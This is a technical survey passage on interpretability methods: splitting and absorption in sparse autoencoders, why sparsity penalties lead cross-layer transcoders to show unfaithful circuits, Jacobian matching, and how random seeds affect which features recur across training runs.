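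This is decent evidence that large dictionaries contain composite latents, but it doesn't identify the basic units. The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also has its own dictionary size and sparsity, so different settings could well split the Einstein latent differently.

### Different levels of detail, or different errors

One reply is that dictionaries of different sizes are all valid, just as maps of a country and of a city are. Leask and colleagues lean towards this view when they advise analysts to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Chanin and colleagues likewise say that an analyst might prefer either a single latent for "L" or separate latents for uppercase and lowercase.

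The reply works for splitting but not for absorption. A latent labelled "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short" is wrong at any level of detail. So are the blends that a low L0 produces, since a latent for French poetry minus Harry Potter is not a coarse description of anything. Even for the coloured shapes, the choice of dictionary is only partly a matter of taste. Both dictionaries describe the activations correctly, and reconstruction error can't show which one matches the network's computation. If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, only the six-latent dictionary has units that match.

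Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that there is one underlying set of features, which SAEs gradually recover as they grow. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many. The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes, because red and blue never occur together, and the nine-latent dictionary does reconstruct them with fewer active latents. A separate result covers some features that exclude each other, provided their strengths vary enough.

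They tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is far more stable than splitting would suggest, but a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a fully absorbed latent could still count as a match for the general feature. Comparing when the latents fire is a better test for absorption, and by that measure the share with matches was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

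Their most useful result concerns a general feature that disappeared and came back. They looked for a latent that fires on all words starting with "a" and recorded the share of such words it caught:

| Latents in the SAE | Active per input | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

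At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" did most of the detection. The largest dictionary avoided this problem, but it also had four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting, which fits the results on low L0. This also suggests that the limit may have contributed to the splitting in the GPT-2 experiment, where L0 stayed near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues tested only vectors that represent whole texts, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for the internal layers of a language model.

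Applied work tends to choose these settings by more practical criteria. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses the penalty strength that brings L0 nearest to 50. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations. It chooses 16 because the smallest dictionary gave broad latents and many latents in the largest never fired. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) studies networks that store images as functions of position, and tries 20 combinations of dictionary size and $k$. It chooses among them by how small an area of the image each latent covers, and larger dictionaries always did better. Feature splitting alone could produce that improvement, even if the network's own features are not so local.

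## How a sparsity penalty changes the circuit a transcoder shows

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's activations contain at one point, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. To study that computation, many researchers use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. A series of transcoders can display a computation as a diagram of features that activate one another. The sparsity penalty affects this diagram as well as the features in it. It can select transcoders that reproduce every layer's output perfectly but omit a step the network takes or add one it doesn't.

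### Replacing layers and tracing a circuit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each token. Every layer adds to this vector in two stages. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one layer of hidden neurons, processes each token separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because many neurons are active at once and most respond to several unrelated things.

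Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximated each MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer in which few units (usually called features) are active. A transcoder has the same form and training objective as an SAE, except that it is trained to match the MLP's output instead of its input. One SAE feature affects later ones through all the neurons of the next MLP, which makes the effect hard to trace. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product of weights.

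Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. If $a^k$ stands for the feature activations in layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

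Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one with the original 18-layer model on prompts where the original gave the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely token about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the prediction error back at every layer, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt. They note that this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

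They then hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. In the simplest case, the weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the dot product of the decoder vector of $s$ and the encoder vector of $t$. If $s$ is active at 3 and the dot product is 0.5, $s$ contributes 1.5. The features and their contributions form a graph, from which the analyst removes everything with little influence on the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph had three main paths. Each led from one of the last three words, through features for saying its first letter, to features for saying "DAG".

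Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders, with an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps compared with 3.7. In one example about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does this, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

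### Representation and computation

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that the field moved from SAEs to transcoders without appreciating how much had changed. An SAE models representation, so it validly describes what the activations contain if each feature has a single meaning and the features together explain the activations, even if it makes the computation hard to follow. A transcoder models computation, and it can have clear features and low error but still describe the wrong procedure, because many procedures turn the same inputs into the same outputs, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods and return identical results.

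Olah thinks transcoders can diverge from the network only to a limited extent, because each one has to match the real activations after a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. His toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within one step. He calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

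### A feature that memorises one input

The network in the toy model takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU units per input do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah trained transcoders on the network's inputs and outputs with a sparsity penalty, and the transcoders easily learned these units.

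He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur in the data. At a rate of 5%, the transcoder learned an extra feature of roughly the form

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. With $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, its activation at $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$. The network contains no unit for $p$ and treats it like any other input, so an analyst who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised it.

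The memorising feature appears because it reduces the sparsity penalty. The correct solution has three active features at $p$, one for each non-zero input, and the memorising feature replaces them with one. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature and $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, this reduces the average penalty by $2\lambda r$. But the three ordinary features must then be inactive at $p$, which makes them less accurate on other inputs. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ is zero at $p$ and still equals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero, but it is wrongly active at $(0, -1, 0)$. Memorising $p$ lowers the total loss only if the reduction in penalty exceeds the added error. In the experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength, which fits this explanation.

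### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The remedy that Olah tried uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. At $p$, the network's slopes for the first three inputs and outputs are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the second table belongs to the memorising feature with $s = 1$. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers only $y_1$ in the network, but lowers all three outputs in the transcoder. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the tables to the training objective. Here it is 6, and no other value of $s$ brings it below 2, so the memorising feature always pays something. Computing whole Jacobians for a real layer would take far too long, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small push in a random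 direction gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, and is cheap.

When Olah added this term, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three inputs stayed slightly distorted. The method works because it compares the two models just outside the data as well as on it. In the running example with copied columns, every surrogate with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ matches the network's outputs. The network's slopes are (0, 2) and the surrogate's are $(w_1, w_2)$, so matching slopes selects the correct surrogate even if $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data.

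Jacobian matching can't distinguish surrogates that agree on all inputs, since their slopes agree too. Olah describes two further limits. First, a transcoder's match can be improved artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features contribute large slopes while barely active, so a penalty on activation strength hardly affects them. A penalty closer to a plain count of active features makes this harder. The second limit comes from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, then whenever it is active the Jacobian contains one large component for it and nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder should leave out those nine, so a perfect match is the wrong target, and it is unclear how close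 the match should be.

### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders weaken the safeguard that Olah relied on. A feature in an early layer can write directly to a later layer's output, so the transcoder can match the later layer without computing anything from that layer's input. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to test whether this happens. It computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ for inputs of +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

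$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. In the same way, $g$ and $h$ depend on $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second layer of the per-layer transcoder read only $e$ to $h$ and was active only when the answer was true, as in the network. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder activated no second-layer features. Of its eight working first-layer features, four each detected one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and the other four detected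 pairs that don't differ. Together they wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output, like a lookup table.

The graph would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, but the network computes it in two. Forcing $e$ to zero on an input where $e$ and $g$ are both 1 changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while the cross-layer transcoder's prediction for the second layer stays at 1. Comparing Jacobians for the second layer alone would also reveal the missing step, since the slope of $i$ with respect to $e$ is 1 in the network and 0 in the transcoder.

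A shortcut can be sparser than the original network, as measured by the average number of active units per input. In the original network, one first-layer neuron is active on average, and the second-layer neuron is active on a quarter of inputs, for a total of 1.25. A full lookup table would have one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12\,q\cdot x - 1)$, which is 1 at the input $q$ and 0 at the other 15. The table would average only 0.75 active features. A per-layer transcoder could use such a table in its first layer, but it would still need a second-layer feature because nothing else can write to that layer.

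The transcoder that Lange and colleagues describe in detail didn't reach this minimum. It had about two active features per input, compared with 1.25 neurons in the real circuit. One possible reason is that they standardised the activations, so "false" was no longer zero and the transcoder had to reproduce it too. The example shows that training can find a one-step shortcut, but the feature count alone doesn't show that the penalty favoured it.

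Full lookup tables also grow quickly. For an AND of $n$ XORs, the network needs $2n + 1$ neurons and the table needs $4^n - 2^n$ features. With ten XORs, that is 21 neurons and more than a million features. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for larger problems, in which case a transcoder would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

### Why extra decoders are nearly free

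Their theoretical argument concerns the price of writing to more layers. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with activation $a$ costs

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a\big),$$

where $W$ is the list of all its decoder vectors joined end to end and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers. The length of the joined vector is

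$$\lVert W\rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N},$$

whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, have a combined length of $Nr$. Ignoring the tanh, one feature that writes to 25 layers costs as much as five separate features. Each extra layer also costs less than the one before: going from nine layers to ten adds only $\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{9} \approx 0.16$ of the price of a new feature. A TopK rule counts active features and ignores their decoders, so under that rule extra layers cost nothing.

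The tanh makes the difference larger for strong features because it levels off at 1. The table compares the penalties for writing to four layers, with $\lambda = 1$. The weak feature has $c\,r\,a = 0.1$ and the strong one has $c\,r\,a = 2$.

| Arrangement | Relative cost without tanh | Weak, with tanh | Strong, with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one layer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| One feature, four layers | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
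| One feature, four layers, lengths added separately | 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Four features, one layer each | 4 | 0.40 | 3.86 |

Lange and colleagues suggest adding the lengths separately for each layer, as in the third row, to remove the advantage, but they hadn't tried it. In the online discussion of their study, a reader reported trying it while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, a family of language models. They said it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers and made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The report was informal, without published numbers. Judging from the table, the difference may have been small because the tanh has already levelled off for strong features, so adding the lengths separately barely changes the penalty. The change would have more effect if the penalty applied a separate tanh to each layer's decoder.

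A light penalty on extra decoders is useful when several layers strengthen one feature together, acting like a single large MLP. A cross-layer feature then describes them better than a chain of copies. But the light penalty also favours shortcuts past real intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues propose to tell the two cases apart by blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should survive if the layers only strengthen the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

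### Signs of shortcuts in real language models

If early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the activations themselves probably don't cause the imbalance.

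They then traced circuits in the larger model Gemma-2-2B, on a few dozen prompts that mixed memorised passages, hand-written sentences and text from the internet. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the predicted token, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers.

The second result is weaker evidence, partly because the two transcoders came from different projects and may have differed in other ways. The graph's method of assigning contributions to layers also favours early ones. When an early feature writes to a later layer, the graph counts the contribution under the early layer, even if the feature correctly summarises several layers that do the same thing. Lange and colleagues call the evidence from real models indirect because nobody knows those models' true circuits.

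### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The transcoders differed most clearly on the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B can recite. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The per-layer graph had two groups of features in late layers. One promoted forms of the word "sell", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. This graph suggested that the model mainly uses general knowledge of grammar and legal text, with a small memorised correction that selects the exact word. The cross-layer graph also had a feature for "sell", but that feature connected mostly to features in the first two layers that recognise individual tokens or are active on nearly everything. This graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features, and it suggested that the model simply looks up a memorised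 sequence.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb-list features generalize. The features fired at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence with a similar list, suppressing them shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing".

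The steering results are fairly good evidence that the model responds to this direction outside the memorised text. They don't establish that the direction is a step in the original computation, because pushing against a feature that promotes present-tense verbs should make other verb forms more likely even if it isn't. The features also missed almost half of the lists they should have detected. Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer account could be correct. Gemma may recite the licence from a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure is an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

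One commenter thought the case might show only that this particular transcoder had missed a feature. The reply was that the loss function rewards such omissions, so they should recur. Deciding between these readings would require many more cases in which an experimenter knows the circuit.

### Does faithfulness mean predicting unusual inputs?

Another commenter objected to the Boolean example, arguing that faithfulness matters only if an unfaithful circuit predicts the wrong behaviour on unusual inputs, so the study should have tried inputs other than +1 and −1.

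A full lookup table fails that test. At $(1, -1, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, the network has $e = 1$ and $g = 0$, so it outputs 0. In the table, the feature for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ fires at $\tfrac12 \times 3 - 1 = \tfrac12$, so the table outputs $\tfrac12$. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained has different features, but its output would probably also differ from the network's on the same kind of query.

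Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful replacement should do well on unusual inputs but said that faithfulness requires more. One program can multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. They give the same answer for every input, but an explanation of how the first works would be wrong about the second. The commenter declined to argue about definitions and said they cared only about wrong predictions.

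The stricter definition matters when people intervene inside a network. Two programs that agree on every input can respond differently if someone changes an intermediate value, as an analyst does when suppressing a feature. The commenter's definition is enough for predicting outputs, but an analyst needs the stricter one to know whether a model actually carried out an intermediate calculation, or what will happen if they edit it.

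### Sharing active features among layers

Later work has looked for better ways to distribute active features, but mainly to lower the error. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a 36-layer Qwen model with 360 active features per token. One version activated exactly ten features in every layer. The other kept the 360 strongest features across all layers.

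| | Ten in every layer | 360 shared among layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Active features in layer 3 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Active features in layer 16 | 10 | 14.4 |
| Active features in layer 36 | 10 | 0.9 |

The shared version put most of its features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. It also gave the first layers more features than their difficulty warranted and left the last layer with fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues link both departures to decoders that add little to the sparsity count, since early features partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. But the imbalance was much milder than in GPT-2 small, and the peak was in layer 16 rather than at the start. A penalty-based version trained for comparison peaked in the same layer, so the extreme first-layer concentration in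 GPT-2 small may not be typical of larger models.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt entirely through features rather than reconstruction errors. The shared version scores higher, but the score doesn't show whether a transcoder has taken a shortcut. In the Boolean example, the cross-layer transcoder makes no errors, so its graph would get a perfect score even though it omits a step. Zhuo and colleagues report no test against a known mechanism. Fixing the number of active features per layer would not guarantee a faithful circuit either, because early features could still write to later layers.

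### Closer checks on the mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues checked their replacement models by changing a feature's activation and comparing the effects with those in the original model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and replacement models with larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A circuit with several steps is therefore less reliable than any one of its steps.

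*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the Jacobian idea to trained transcoders. Following *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues), it measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, which is 1 when their slopes have the same pattern. The similarity was about 0.3 for a per-layer transcoder of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copied individual neurons, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected if superposition blurs the network's Jacobian, as Olah argued, but 0.3 is low enough to cast doubt on many of the links in a per-layer graph too.

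Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The connections could still be faithful, however, since a feature that correctly summarises neurons in several layers need not resemble any one of them.

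A network with known units allows a more direct test. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. It then trained a per-layer transcoder and an SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0, and compared their learned output directions with those of the real neurons. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, so predicting a layer's output from its input helped considerably. But the transcoder's features still fell well short of matching the neurons, since an equal blend of two features would also score 0.71. This was under ideal conditions, with a normalised error of only 0.01 for the transcoder.

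## How starting weights and random seeds change the result

Two fits of a surrogate with the same data, penalty and settings can give different results if they start from different weights. Software usually draws these weights at random, and the seed determines the draw. Analysts can calculate the effect of the starting weights exactly for a linear surrogate, but for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) they have to train several and compare them. In large dictionaries, researchers often find that fewer than half of the features recur.

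### Gradient descent on the running example

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In the running example, the network computes $2x_2$ and the data always have $x_1 = x_2$. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the error without a penalty is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. Its slope is $2(w_1 + w_2 - 2)$ for both weights, so each step changes both by the same amount, and they stop moving once they sum to 2. The difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ stays at its starting value, and the result is

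$$(w_1, w_2) = \left(1 + \tfrac{d}{2},\; 1 - \tfrac{d}{2}\right).$$

| Start | Difference $d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (0, 2) |
| (2, −2) | 4 | (3, −1) |

Gradient descent always reaches the perfectly fitting surrogate closest to its starting weights. It therefore behaves like ridge regression with a vanishingly small penalty on distance from the starting weights instead of from zero. Researchers call this implicit regularization because the preference among equally good fits comes from the procedure and isn't in the objective.

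Small random starting weights hide the problem. If both weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the final $w_1$ is 1 give or take 0.07. Every run then returns roughly (1, 1), so an analyst who tries ten seeds will see ten similar, wrong explanations. With a standard deviation of 1, the final $w_1$ varies by about 0.7, and roughly one run in six gives one of the inputs a negative weight.

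If the inputs have a correlation of 0.99 instead of being exact copies, (0, 2) is the unique best fit, and gradient descent eventually reaches it from any start. But gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights about 200 times as fast as their difference. From (0, 0), the weights first go almost straight to (1, 1), where $R^2$ is already 0.995, and then move slowly towards (0, 2). An analyst who stops training when $R^2$ reaches 0.99 gets two weights of just over 0.9, so the stopping time also affects which surrogate is reported.

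### When a small start gives a sparse surrogate

The preference changes if the surrogate builds each weight by multiplying trained numbers together, as a network with two layers does. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear model in which each weight is $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$ and every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. The weights $\beta_i$ therefore start at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. They proved that if gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

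$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

When $\alpha$ is large, each $\beta_i/\alpha^2$ is close to zero, where $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. When $\alpha$ is very small, $q$ grows almost in proportion to $|z|$, so training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is usually sparse.

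This happens because the slope of the error with respect to $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so larger numbers grow faster. When the starting values are tiny, a weight with a slightly steeper slope grows much larger than the others and completes the fit while they are still negligible. When the starting values are large, each $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes by only a small fraction of its size, and the weights $\beta_i$ move much as in plain gradient descent.

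With exact copies, both slopes are equal and the result is (1, 1) for every $\alpha$. Recording $x_1$ in units that make it 1.1 times as large is enough to break the symmetry:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.90) |
| 0.01 | (1.31, 0.55) |
| 0.0001 | (1.56, 0.28) |
| $10^{-11}$ | (1.80, 0.02) |

All four surrogates fit perfectly. The top row matches ridge regression, and the bottom row is close to the lasso solution, (1.82, 0). The sparse surrogate again puts most of its weight on the wrong input. The table also shows that reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to get close to the ridge solution, but their guarantee for the lasso solution requires an exponentially small $\alpha$. They suggest this is why the sparse limit has been hard to show in experiments.

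The theorem covers squared error and a perfect fit. For classifiers, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that training for long enough leads to the sparse preference even when the starting weights are arbitrarily large, so the result depends on the length of training as well as the starting scale. The theorem doesn't cover SAEs either, because they never reconstruct activations perfectly and their encoders are not linear. Woodworth and colleagues saw similar behaviour in deep ReLU networks, but their formula can't predict which dictionary an SAE will learn.

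### How researchers match features between runs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To compare two runs, researchers measure how similar the latents' directions are, usually by the cosine between decoder columns. They then pair the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, or a nearest-neighbour rule, which lets several latents share one partner. They count a pair as the same feature if its similarity exceeds a threshold, most often 0.7.

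The pairing rule matters when one run splits a feature that another keeps whole. If both halves are similar enough to the whole feature, the nearest-neighbour rule counts both as shared, while one-to-one pairing counts only one. This seems rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules matched almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1.

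The threshold has a much larger effect. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance: when Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of two dictionaries at random, no pair reached it. But it is also far from identity, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. For example, let one run learn three perpendicular axes and another learn the directions

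$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2).$$

These are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space, but none has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis. The runs share no features at a similarity threshold of 0.7 and all of them at 0.65.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the matching criterion matters for real SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens, pairing latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. For one SAE of the language model Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens, both pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had similarities above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%.

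Having the same partner can mean very little. In one of their examples, from another SAE, a latent for medical topics had a partner for mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three examples the partners also had the same index number, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless both SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, some of the agreement on partners may come from those shared starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) raises the same concern about earlier work that matched SAEs from neighbouring layers, because those SAEs all used the same seed.

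### What the seed studies found

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They paired latents across SAEs twice, once by encoder similarity and once by decoder similarity, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

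Many latents that appeared in only one run had clear explanations, though on average they were harder to explain than shared ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run fired on fragments of longer words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that an analyst would find interpretable.

Later studies used other networks and criteria, all with a threshold of 0.7:

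| Study | Network | Latents | Condition for counting a feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder match in 1 other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | decoder matches in 2 other runs | 64% |
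| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | decoder matches in 1 other run | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | same | 4,096 | same | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | same | 32,768 | same | 54.5% |

The rows from different studies are hard to compare, and even within one experiment the headline figure depends on how stability is defined. In the GPT-2 experiment, 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, the average feature reappeared in 75% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none.

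Runs of larger SAEs have more features in common, even though the matched share fell from 91.8% to 54.5%. The number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856, but larger SAEs also add many features that the next run doesn't find. Part of the fall may come from the widest SAE having 64 active latents per input instead of 32, because several studies found less overlap with more active latents. In the GPT-2 experiment, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues found a drop from 64% at $k = 64$ to 3% at $k = 256$, where most latents rarely fired. Of the latents that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable.

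Longer training reduces the share of features that almost never reappear, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8%. Most of these studies also kept the order of the training data fixed, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes runs easier to match. Two teams that trained SAEs independently would likely find less in common than these studies did.

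### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs to study how features that recur (stable features) differ from those that don't. Stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones. To allow for this, they removed either a set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

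The region occupied by the unstable features recurred across runs even though their individual directions did not, so these features weren't simply noise. Directions from one run could account for the unstable features of another almost as well as for those of their own run. This resembles the example with three axes, where two runs divide one space differently. In a simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

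The region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, with unstable features occupying about 60% of the available dimensions by a measure of effective dimension. Even a random direction would lie largely inside a subspace of that size. A classifier that learned to recognize unstable features by direction in one run did nearly as well in another, which is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

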